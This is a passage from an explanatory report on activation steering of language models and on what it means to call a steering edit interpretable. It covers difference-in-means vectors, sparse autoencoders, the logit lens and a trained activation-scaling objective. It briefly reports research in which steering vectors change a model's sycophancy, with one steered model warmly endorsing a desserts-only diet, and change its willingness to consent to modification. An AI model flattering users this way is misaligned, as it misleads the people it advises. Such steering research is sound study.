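# Interpretable Steering Interventions in Language Models: Parameter Count, Expressiveness and Transparency

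## How a language model is steered from the inside

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Developers usually change its behaviour by rewording its instructions or training it further. Researchers can also change some of the numbers the model is computing with while it processes a text, which is usually called steering. The change can be as small as one fixed list of numbers added at one point in the computation. An edit that small seems simple enough for a person to inspect, unlike a retrained network with billions of weights. Whether a person really could inspect it depends partly on what the inside of a model looks like.

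### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several "heads" that work in parallel and move information from one token to another. The feed-forward part processes each token separately.

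Each layer computes something from a token's list of numbers and adds the result to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. At any point, the stream is just the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

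This layout makes steering easy. Layers add vectors to the stream, so a researcher can add one too, and every later layer can read it unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the seventh number in an activation vector to mean anything on its own. Researchers have to look for meaning in directions, which are mixtures of many of the numbers.

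After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation vector by an output matrix, called the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Raising the second logit to 1 would change them to about 0.73 and 0.27. An edit anywhere in the model changes the output only if it changes the logits.

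### Prompt, weights or activations

A prompt changes only the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the fixed numbers in the model's matrices, which affects every text the model handles afterwards. An activation intervention changes the vectors the model computes as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the weights. When the researcher stops applying it, the model returns to its original behavior. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the three methods using a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting picks the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

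The distinction between editing weights and editing activations is not always sharp. Adding a fixed vector at every token has the same effect as changing a layer's bias, the constant that many layers already add to their output, so whether the edit is described as a change to weights or to activations is partly a matter of convention.

### Building a steering vector

In a toy model, each activation vector has only two numbers. A researcher runs formal texts through the model and finds that the activation vectors at one layer average (2, 1). For informal texts, they average (0, 1). The steering vector is the difference, v = (2, 0). To make the model write more formally, the researcher multiplies v by a steering strength, say 0.5, and adds the result, (1, 0), to the activations at that layer while the model generates text. An activation of (0.4, 3) becomes (1.4, 3). A strength of −0.5 subtracts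 (1, 0) instead, steering the model toward informal writing, and a strength of zero leaves the activations unchanged.

In general, write $\mu_P$ for the average activation vector of the first set of texts at the chosen layer, $\mu_N$ for the average of the contrasting set, and α for the steering strength. The steering vector v, and the edited version h′ of an activation vector h at that layer, are then

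$$v = \mu_P - \mu_N, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The standard name for this method is *difference in means*, and *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls it the most widely used way to get a steering vector.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two batches have in common, which is why the second number dropped out above, but it keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to formality. Suppose the formal texts were also longer, and the second number reflected length, so that they averaged (2, 3). Then v would be (2, 2), and the "formality" vector would push towards longer text as well. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format among the differences that enter the vector this way, and treats the choice of contrasting texts as a central problem of the method.

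In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. In their best-known example, the prompts are "Love" and "Hate". They padded the two to the same number of tokens, ran both through the model and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a strength, usually below 15, and added the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. They also made a wedding vector for GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding it at layer 6, where it worked best, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

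Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that deriving a vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy and did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They average over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the target behaviour and once in the other letter. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers record activations at the answer letter, average the differences within each pair across all pairs, and add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

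The two prompts in a pair differ only in one token, the letter A or B, and the activations always separate by that letter, whatever it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues did not see them separate by behaviour as well until about a third of the way through the layers (for refusal in the 7-billion-weight model, quite suddenly at layer 10). A vector from an earlier layer could easily represent the letter rather than the behaviour.

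On the questions about consenting to be changed, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the consenting answer an average probability of 0.57 without the vector, 0.83 with the vector at strength 1, and 0.45 at strength −1. A written instruction raised this to 0.79 without the vector and 0.93 with it. On the same kind of test, the vector meant to increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, barely changed the score, from 0.63 to 0.60. Yet in free conversation, the smaller model warmly endorsed a diet of only desserts with its sycophancy vector at strength 2, and advised against it at −2. Multiple-choice scores and open-ended text appear to measure somewhat different things.

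Other methods edit a different part of the model. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Inference-Time Intervention takes the mean difference between attention-head activations on true and false statements and shifts the activations in those heads.

The arithmetic of the toy example is exact only at the layer where the researcher makes the edit. Later layers respond nonlinearly to a shift of (1, 0), so doubling the strength need not double the effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths degrade the text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, a software toolkit for steering, warn that the effect can have several peaks as the strength rises, or become unstable. Any large enough shift will change the output, so a careful experiment needs a comparison. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds random vectors of the same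 length as the steering vector, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of adding any vector of that length.

### Concepts as directions

The usual justification for adding vectors to a model's activations is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If formality is a direction, moving the activations along it should make the output more formal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and criticizes how those papers use it. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, has known counterexamples. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. The weak version,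 that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any exception can be dismissed as not being one of the "some".

Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one concept and one dataset. An experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello shows why the wording of the concept matters. Researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a separating direction, to the network's activations. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. Someone who tried only the first description could have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

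### Other ways to edit and to read

Weight edits can be small too. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and train an addition to it:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k (Hu and colleagues swap the letters A and B). At rank 1, A is a single column a and B is a single row b, and the output for an input x becomes $Wx + a(b \cdot x)$. The product $b \cdot x$ is a number that measures how far the input points along b, and the adapter adds a multiplied by that number. The adapter therefore behaves rather like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

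Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, trains a small function that edits activations within a low-dimensional subspace while the weights stay frozen.

All of these start from a behaviour or task that somebody has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions that nobody chose. It is a separately trained network that turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z and then tries to rebuild h from that list. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

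$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

The autoencoder is trained to copy each activation vector accurately while keeping most entries of z at zero, so it represents each vector with a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, a column of $W_d$, which a researcher can add to the stream like any steering vector. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active, and they call it monosemantic if it responds to one describable thing. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the method needs no labelled examples and gives more monosemantic features than comparable methods. In a well-known example from 2024, Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing that feature's activation shifted the model's answers towards the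 bridge.

The logit lens is purely a reading tool. Activation vectors have the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from multiplying an early one by the output matrix $W_U$, as if the model stopped there, and looking at which tokens score highest. The writer nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, after finding that in GPT-2 the guesses move fairly steadily towards the final answer as one goes up the layers. It also works on an edit. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the output,

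$$W_U(h + \alpha v) = W_U h + \alpha W_U v,$$

so $W_U v$ lists the tokens that v would raise or lower if no later layer reacted to it. Later layers do react, of course. The lens also has a bias of its own: *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. A readable list of tokens is a hint about a vector's meaning, and a blank or garbled one doesn't prove that it has none.

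Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the same sentence with "Italy", saves the activation vector at one layer and one token, and pastes it into the same place in the run with "France". If the model now answers "Rome", the activation at that place carried the information about the country.

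### Two lines of work that met

The idea of pushing a network along a direction is older than any of these tools. Turner and colleagues trace it to image generators, where by 2016 researchers had a direction that added smiles to faces, and to word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The word arithmetic was less reliable than its reputation suggests. Lee and colleagues cite one set of embeddings that scored 75% on an analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text model that tracked sentiment, and by fixing its value they could control the sentiment of the text the model wrote. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for vectors that would make a frozen model produce a given sentence almost word for word. Turner and colleagues then computed their vectors by subtraction alone,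 without a search.

Other researchers edited activations to learn whether a model *uses* a piece of information, rather than to control the model. A probe can't show this, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Patching does this, and Geiger and colleagues refined it by swapping only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. In the two-number toy model, replacing only the first number of (2, 1) with the first number of (0, 3) gives (0, 1). If the first number represents formality, the model should now treat a formal text as informal and otherwise behave as before.

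*ReFT* joined the two lines of work by modifying the subspace swap. It replaces the value copied from the other run with one learned in training to help with some task. The operation on the activations is nearly the same, but unlike the swap, it doesn't test a claim about what the subspace holds, because a subspace that holds nothing a person could name would satisfy the training objective just as well.

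Ostermann and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of steering because it acts on directions that could match human concepts, but they also warn that changing a model's behaviour does not mean anyone has captured its reasoning. Both points can apply to the toy vector. It consists of two numbers that anyone can write down, but it might make the model formal every time even if the model has no representation of formality and is responding to something else that accompanied formality in the two batches of text. This leaves open whether an edit that controls a model also explains anything about it.

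## What "interpretable" can mean when said of an intervention

Researchers often call a new steering method interpretable, but they mean different things by the word. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering into small weight changes on individual attention heads and neurons, describes its changes as "directly interpretable" because a reader can see which head or neuron each one applies to. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) says an interpretable intervention flips the model's chosen answer, leaves other tokens alone and touches few places. Someone worried about side effects would probably want instead to know what the edit will do on an untried prompt.

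Before there was work on steering, Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning papers repeatedly claimed interpretability without defining it. He concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas, and asked researchers to define it before claiming it.

### Four properties of an edit

The field has no agreed definitions of "interpretable" for edits. This report uses a working division into the four properties below, but other divisions would be defensible. The example is the toy formality vector (2, 0), applied at strength 0.5.

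An edit has a *readable form* if a person can write down what it changes and where, and check that the description is correct. For example, "add (1, 0) to the activation vector at layer 12, at every token" qualifies because anyone with access to the model can confirm that this is the edit being applied.

An intervention has a *known meaning* if there is evidence that what it changes represents a stated concept in the model's own computation. For the toy vector, a successful subspace swap on the first number would be good evidence. The fact that someone averaged over texts they considered formal is much weaker evidence.

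An intervention has a *traced mechanism* if someone has found and tested the route by which the edit changes the output. Some attention heads and feed-forward parts in the later layers react to the added (1, 0) and raise certain logits. A researcher who thinks they have found those parts can set their outputs back to the unedited values and see whether the extra formality disappears.

Finally, an intervention has a *predictable effect* if someone who knows the edit can say in advance what it will do on new inputs, including its side effects. For example, they might predict that a letter to a landlord will lose its contractions, a recipe will hardly change, and neither will get longer.

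These senses of "interpretable" all come in degrees, and they need different kinds of evidence. We can determine whether an edit has a readable form by reading the code. Testing predictability requires written forecasts and prompts that the forecaster has not seen.

### How they relate to Lipton's distinctions

Lipton was writing about whole predictive models, such as decision trees and linear models. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses all three notions, and caps the depth of its decision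 trees to keep them simulatable.

Known meaning is roughly decomposability applied to edits. Simulatability is harder to carry over, because a person can simulate the edit but not the edited model. Anyone can add (1, 0) to (0.4, 3) by hand, but nobody can work through billions of weights, so the edited model is as hard to simulate as the original. Readable form keeps the part of Lipton's idea that concerns what a person can take in, and predictable effect keeps the part about getting the output right. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measures simulatability by the output. It asked people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return and counted the correct answers, though it notes that there is no set protocol for this measurement. Predictable effect is looser than simulatability in one respect, since the forecaster can use a rule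 of thumb that keeps working instead of reproducing the calculation.

Algorithmic transparency has no counterpart among the four, because it concerns how the edit was obtained. Difference in means is highly transparent in this sense, since the same texts and layer always give the same vector, but that doesn't establish what the vector means.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's notions as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is plausible for a model small enough to think through as a whole, but it fails for edits, because most of what matters happens in the frozen network downstream of the change.

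### Steering judged as a form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues offer a contrasting way to look at steering, in which interpretability hardly figures. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering belongs with prompting and fine-tuning as a form of *adaptation*, which they define as any systematic method that reliably modifies a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. On this definition the mechanism is secondary to the result. They compare methods by eight criteria:

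- reliability: behaviour stays stable across repeated trials and similar inputs
- generalization: the change carries over to settings that were absent in training
- specificity: the change has little spillover into unrelated behaviour
- compute efficiency: training and running the method cost little
- data efficiency: the method works with few or noisy examples
- composability: several adaptations combine without harmful interactions
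- usability: people can easily apply and evaluate the method
- reversibility: someone can undo or adjust the change without lasting side effects

Transparency appears only under the usability criterion, listed with clear procedures and compatible tools. It has no visible effect on the scoring, so a method could get top marks without anyone understanding what it does inside the model. Prompting does well on usability because it needs no special expertise. LoRA does badly because it needs training infrastructure, and difference-based steering gets a mixed mark because the user has to find the right layer and tune the strength.

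An intervention can meet their criteria of efficiency, reversibility and effectiveness without being interpretable. A steering vector of random numbers takes almost no effort to make, and setting its strength to zero removes it, so it is efficient and reversible, but a reader learns nothing from it. At a high enough strength it is also effective, if that only means changing the output. Reliability comes closer to one of the four properties, because a thousand trials with the same result support a forecast about the next similar input. That support weakens as inputs become less similar to those tested, which is where people most want a forecast.

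An edit isn't interpretable just because the model is. Some models route their computation through named concepts, but anyone can add a random vector to one of those models too. An interpretable direction may also fail to steer the model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a researcher could find a direction that tracks honesty very accurately, push along it, and see no effect.

### Hard cases

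No property guarantees the other three. The easiest way to see this is to try them on awkward examples.

| Case | Readable form | Known meaning | Traced mechanism | Predictable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | To people; unsettled for the model | No | Partly |
| A few numbers in a random basis | Yes | No | No | Not from the numbers |
| Vector labelled "honesty" | Yes, as a list of numbers | Only a label | No | Not from the label |
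| Last-layer vector that boosts one word | Yes | A word, not a concept | Yes | For the next token |
| Documented rule of a thousand lines | Line by line | Yes | Yes | Not by reading alone |
| Full retraining to write in lowercase | No | No | No | Yes, for capital letters |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. Strictly speaking, it is not an intervention because it changes the input, but it is an alternative to steering and looks like the most readable control. Everyone understands "Answer formally", but how those words affect the output is much less clear, so understanding the instruction is not the same as understanding the control. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how models learn from examples in a prompt, and that results shift with the phrasing and with the order of the examples. They also mention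 "prompt drift", where a small rewording meant to improve one thing alters something unrelated.

Someone could memorise an edit that consists of a few numbers, each multiplying a randomly chosen direction, and still not understand what it means. Lipton similarly argues that a model with anonymous input features is not decomposable, however simple the rest of it is.

The vector labelled "honesty" is a more common and more misleading case. According to *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), representation engineering gets such vectors by running sentences chosen for the concept through a model and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most. The label therefore describes the sentences used to find the vector. Suppose that adding the vector v to the activations with strength α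 makes the model more candid as α increases. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this would show that the intervention changes the distribution of outputs, but not that v is a variable through which the model computes honesty. The vector might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut, and a quite different vector might work equally well. They would want to see the effect carry over to other kinds of text, stay specific to honesty, and combine properly with interventions on other parts of the computation.

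Claims that go beyond the evidence in this way seem to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the method had shown. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

The mechanism is easy to explain when a vector is added after the last layer. No later layer processes it, so the logit-lens product $\alpha W_U v$ is the exact change in the logits, apart from rescaling. If the vector raises one word's logit by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the word's odds increase by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. This calculation describes the whole mechanism without involving any concept. The vector's effect is also harder to predict over a long text, because every extra appearance of the word becomes part of the text the model continues from.

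A person could read every line of a thousand-line rule and still be unable to say what the rule as a whole will do, even if each line correctly gives a condition, a change to the activations, the concept involved and the experiment that confirmed the route. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point about very large sets of simple rules. Lipton even suggests that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. Similarly, if only one line of the rule applies to any given token, a person can follow a single case quickly, but anticipating all the cases is as hard as ever.

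The retrained model in the last row is the opposite of the thousand-line rule. Its developers adjusted billions of weights, and although nobody can say what any adjustment stands for, anyone can predict that the next answer will contain no capital letters. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. The prediction covers only the intended effect. People would have to test the model to find out whether the retraining also made it worse at arithmetic.

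### Building interpretability in

Researchers can try to make an edit interpretable at several stages, including training, where they can add a term for interpretability to the objective. Stoehr and colleagues train an edit to flip the model's answer while penalising it for disturbing the probabilities of other tokens and for using many parameters. This approach is practical because a computer can calculate both penalties. But the objective includes no human judgement, so whether people understand the resulting edit better has to be tested separately.

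*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the objective differently, to control what a model learns from people's preferences. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one was the better liked. Suppose the better-liked answers also happen to be more flattering, and the developers don't want to teach flattery. They take a steering vector for flattery, u, and ask how much steering the original model with it raises the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

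$$A_u(x, y) = \log \pi_0^{u}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_0^{u}$ is the same model with the vector added. If A is 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one, flattery already accounts for part of the preference, and the modified objective puts less pressure on the model to learn that preference as a general change in behaviour. The steering vector is used here for measurement during training. This works only if the vector represents flattery, so knowing what the vector represents matters more here than in ordinary steering.

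A second option is to restrict the form of the edit. An activation scalar can only strengthen, weaken or reverse an activation vector, so the researcher knows before training what kind of change the edit will make. *Steer2Edit* restricts its edits to individual heads and neurons. Such restrictions guarantee a readable form, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Steer2Edit* found that its edits for safety and truthfulness fell on a few attention heads, while those for efficient reasoning spread over neurons in many layers, and it concludes that these components mediate the behaviours. The coefficients show where the method made its changes, but the claim that the unedited model produces the behaviours in those same places is about mechanism and needs a separate test.

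Developers can also change the model instead of the edit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which every logit breaks down into at most 160 of the thousands of available concepts, though 160 is still a lot for a person to read. During some phases of training, the developers inject a concept's direction at the tokens labelled with that concept, just as a user would when steering, and train the model to respond to it. They report that this improved every metric on a steering benchmark and left general performance mostly unchanged. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, finds that models which enforce transparency through their architecture, including concept bottleneck models, typically do worse than ordinary ones on large and complex tasks.

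The remaining option is to make many edits in the usual way and keep the ones that people can understand. How much effectiveness this sacrifices depends on whether understandable edits also tend to work well. If ranking edits by interpretability and by effectiveness gave the same order, nothing would be lost. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders in pairs to test whether the one with the higher interpretability score also gives the larger gain in steering. It also selects individual features for their usefulness.

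Selection and training terms both optimise a score, a weakness that restrictions on form largely avoid. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automated interpretability scores were high even for random structure. Lipton similarly worried that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people's demands may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

### The argument for wanting interpretable edits

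The case for interpretable edits is scattered across the literature and rarely appears in one place. Put together, it has four premises.

1. Behavioural tests cannot cover every input.
2. Understanding an edit supports predictions beyond the tests.
3. Small edits are easier to understand than large ones.
4. The power lost by keeping an edit small is acceptable.

If all four hold, developers should prefer small edits that they understand, at least where a surprise would be costly.

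Tests can't cover every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever type. The more serious problem is that testers check only what they have thought of. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of tool use, in which a model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, a steering method based on principal component analysis made the right decision slightly more often than prompting did, 42.0% against 40.5%. In the follow-up, where the decision has to lead to a result, steering succeeded 16.25% of the time and prompting 24.5%, so someone who had tested only the opening decision would have picked the worse method.

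The claim that understanding supports prediction is more contested. Its best-known illustration comes from medicine, and Lipton retells it. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a *lower* risk to patients who also had asthma. In the data this was correct, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively. Had a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the very treatment that made the prediction true. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the model's accuracy, whereas a doctor who could read the rule would have spotted the trouble at once. (The doctor would also have needed to know how hospitals treat asthma, which no inspection of the model would reveal.)

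Joshi and colleagues make the same point about interventions on language models. They list interventions that worked in testing and failed later, such as model edits that reverted when someone paraphrased the prompt and steering vectors that were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that people who know why an intervention works can tell which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is wrong. A developer who knows that the "formality" vector also encodes length can expect trouble in an application that needs short answers, before testing it there.

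There are two decent objections. The first, from *the limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post about future general AI systems, is that the behaviour of a complex agent in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict it faster than running the agent. Understanding would then have no advantage over testing, though the post allows that coarser models of the system might make robust but limited predictions. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the second, that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection is strongest against the second premise, which promises help in the cases the tests don't cover.

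In support of the premise that smaller edits are easier to understand, Stoehr and colleagues say that activation scalars are easy to understand because they only strengthen or weaken directions already in the model. The hard cases show that a short edit can be meaningless, but the premise only requires small edits to be easier to understand on the whole. A deeper difficulty is deciding what someone has to understand. AI Frontiers doubts that anyone could compress a model whose weights fill terabytes into a paragraph, since if that were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. This argument may not apply to a small edit, because a person only needs to explain the change, but that depends on how much of the network the effect passes through. A paragraph may be enough if the effect passes through a handful of later components, but if it passes through most of the network,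 explaining the edit could be nearly as hard as explaining the model.

Stoehr and colleagues report little loss of power from using activation scalars instead of full steering vectors. On two synthetic tasks, the scalars did about as well at flipping answers and leaving other tokens alone, but that is too little evidence to generalise far. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason. He notes that using a transparent medical model to win doctors' trust in the short term might get in the way of better care later. How much loss is acceptable also depends on the job, since slightly clumsy control could be much worse for refusing dangerous requests than for tone.

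### The case for relying on tests

The rival view is that a prompt or a fine-tune that has passed thorough tests needs no inner explanation. The simplest argument for it is that prompts often work better. For one part of their benchmark, Cai and colleagues built vectors from 1,014 questions, each with and without an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase," and then tried to induce the same behaviour on new questions without the instruction. Other target behaviours included writing one sentence, avoiding commas and ending with a question, all of which a program can check. On all three models tested, prompting beat every reported steering method at following instructions, and it also had the highest follow-up success in the tool-use tasks. It would be odd to choose a less effective control because its internal workings are easier to describe, particularly if the description has never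 prevented a failure.

There is also a principled version, a pragmatic standard for interpretability research that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues. Under this standard, researchers should choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. The AI Frontiers article argues that developers should set safety objectives and engineer a model's compliance with them directly, without tracing mechanisms. It objects mainly to the demand for a traced mechanism, and is less opposed to small edits than its title suggests, because it favours working with representations, which steering vectors do.

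*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that putting interpretability before accuracy in medicine is a "lethal prejudice", since patients may die because of a less accurate diagnosis. It argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this preference into account. This is a rather limited defence of interpretability, because it explains why people might want an edit they can inspect but gives no grounds for expecting the edit to be safer.

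Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatic view more directly, arguing that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out other explanations under which the edit would fail at the real goal. The formality vector would pass any test in which formal texts are also long, whether it had captured formality or length. A defender of testing can fairly reply that the test should include some short formal texts. But someone has to think of length before they can write that test, and it is an open question whether inspecting the edit helps them think of it. If people who have studied an edit predict its failures no better than people who have seen only its test scores, then the second premise is false in practice, and the tests might as well be used alone.

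## Effective, faithful and minimal: the activation-scaling proposal

Testing whether people can predict an edit's failures is slow and expensive because it requires human forecasters. In October 2024, Stoehr and colleagues proposed a definition that doesn't require forecasters: an interpretable intervention is effective, faithful and minimal. They train edits to score well on all three qualities.

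Stoehr and colleagues start from the premise that a component can count as important for a task only if changing it changes what the model does on that task. They accept that this isn't enough, because changing some other component might work just as well. Researchers who wanted to locate a behaviour usually edited one place in the model, while those who wanted to steer a model edited it all over without asking which parts mattered. Stoehr and colleagues start with an edit that acts everywhere and rely on training to remove most of it. Others had already scaled the outputs of attention heads after finding which ones were important, but learning a scalar for every place at once, with no prior search, was new.

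### Adding a vector or scaling one

The paper compares two edits trained in the same way. Both act at many points in the model, where a point is a combination of a layer, a token position and a site (the output of the attention part, the output of the feed-forward part, or the residual stream after the layer). At each point, the edit changes the activation vector h to

$$h' = h + \beta v \quad \text{(steering vector)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h(1 + \beta\alpha) \quad \text{(activation scalar)}.$$

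Here β is the steering strength (α in the difference-in-means formulas), and α is now a learned activation scalar. Each point has its own v or α, but one β controls the whole edit.

If h = (2, 1) and α = 0.5, then β = 1 lengthens the vector to (3, 1.5) and β = −1 shortens it to (1, 0.5). If α were 1.5, β = −1 would reverse it to (−1, −0.5). Scaling always keeps the result on the line through zero and (2, 1), whereas adding a vector could move h anywhere.

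Now suppose a prompt claims that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. Call the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of "Paris" the gap. In an invented model, an early attention head adds 2.0 to the gap, a feed-forward part adds −0.5 and a late attention head adds 0.1. The gap is 1.6, which makes "Berlin" about five times as likely as "Paris". Give the early head a scalar of α = 1 and leave everything else alone. At β = +1 the head's contribution doubles to 4.0 and the gap rises to 3.6. At β = −1 its contribution vanishes, the gap falls to −0.4, and the model answers "Paris". A single learned number has moved the answer both ways. (The sum is too tidy for a real network, where the later components would react to the change in the early head.)

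### The objective, term by term

The effectiveness term rewards an edit for moving the answer in both directions. Write $\Delta_n^+$ for the gap on prompt n when β = +1, and $\Delta_n^-$ for the gap when β = −1. Over N prompts,

$$E_m = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\; m - \Delta_n^+) + \max(0,\; m + \Delta_n^-)\Big].$$

An edit gets the best possible score, 0, if the right answer leads by at least the margin m at β = +1 and trails by at least m at β = −1. Any shortfall lowers the score in proportion to its size, but exceeding the margin doesn't raise it, which makes this a hinge loss. With m = 0, the edit to the early head scores 0. With m = 1, it scores −0.6, because "Paris" leads by only 0.4 at β = −1. Raising α to 1.3 removes this shortfall, because the head's contribution at β = −1 becomes −0.6 and the gap becomes −1.0.

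The faithfulness term is meant to keep the edit from disturbing other tokens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match:

$$F = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_n^+ \,\|\, p_n\big) + D_{KL}\big(p_n^- \,\|\, p_n\big)\Big], \qquad D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p'(t)\log\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}.$$

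Here $p_n$ is the unedited model's distribution over the next token t, and $p_n^+$ and $p_n^-$ are the edited ones. Stoehr and colleagues call an intervention faithful if it affects only the two answer tokens, but the formula also penalizes changes to those tokens because it sums over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the unedited model gives "Berlin" 0.75, "Paris" 0.15 and everything else 0.10. An edit that only swaps the first two probabilities is ideal by the verbal definition, yet its penalty is about 0.97. Some of the trade-off between effectiveness and faithfulness is therefore built into the formula.

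For minimality, the natural thing to penalise is the number of parameters that aren't zero, known as the $\ell_0$ norm. Training by gradient descent can't do much with a count, because moving a scalar from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged and so gives no sign of progress. Stoehr and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, in its place:

$$M = -\sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

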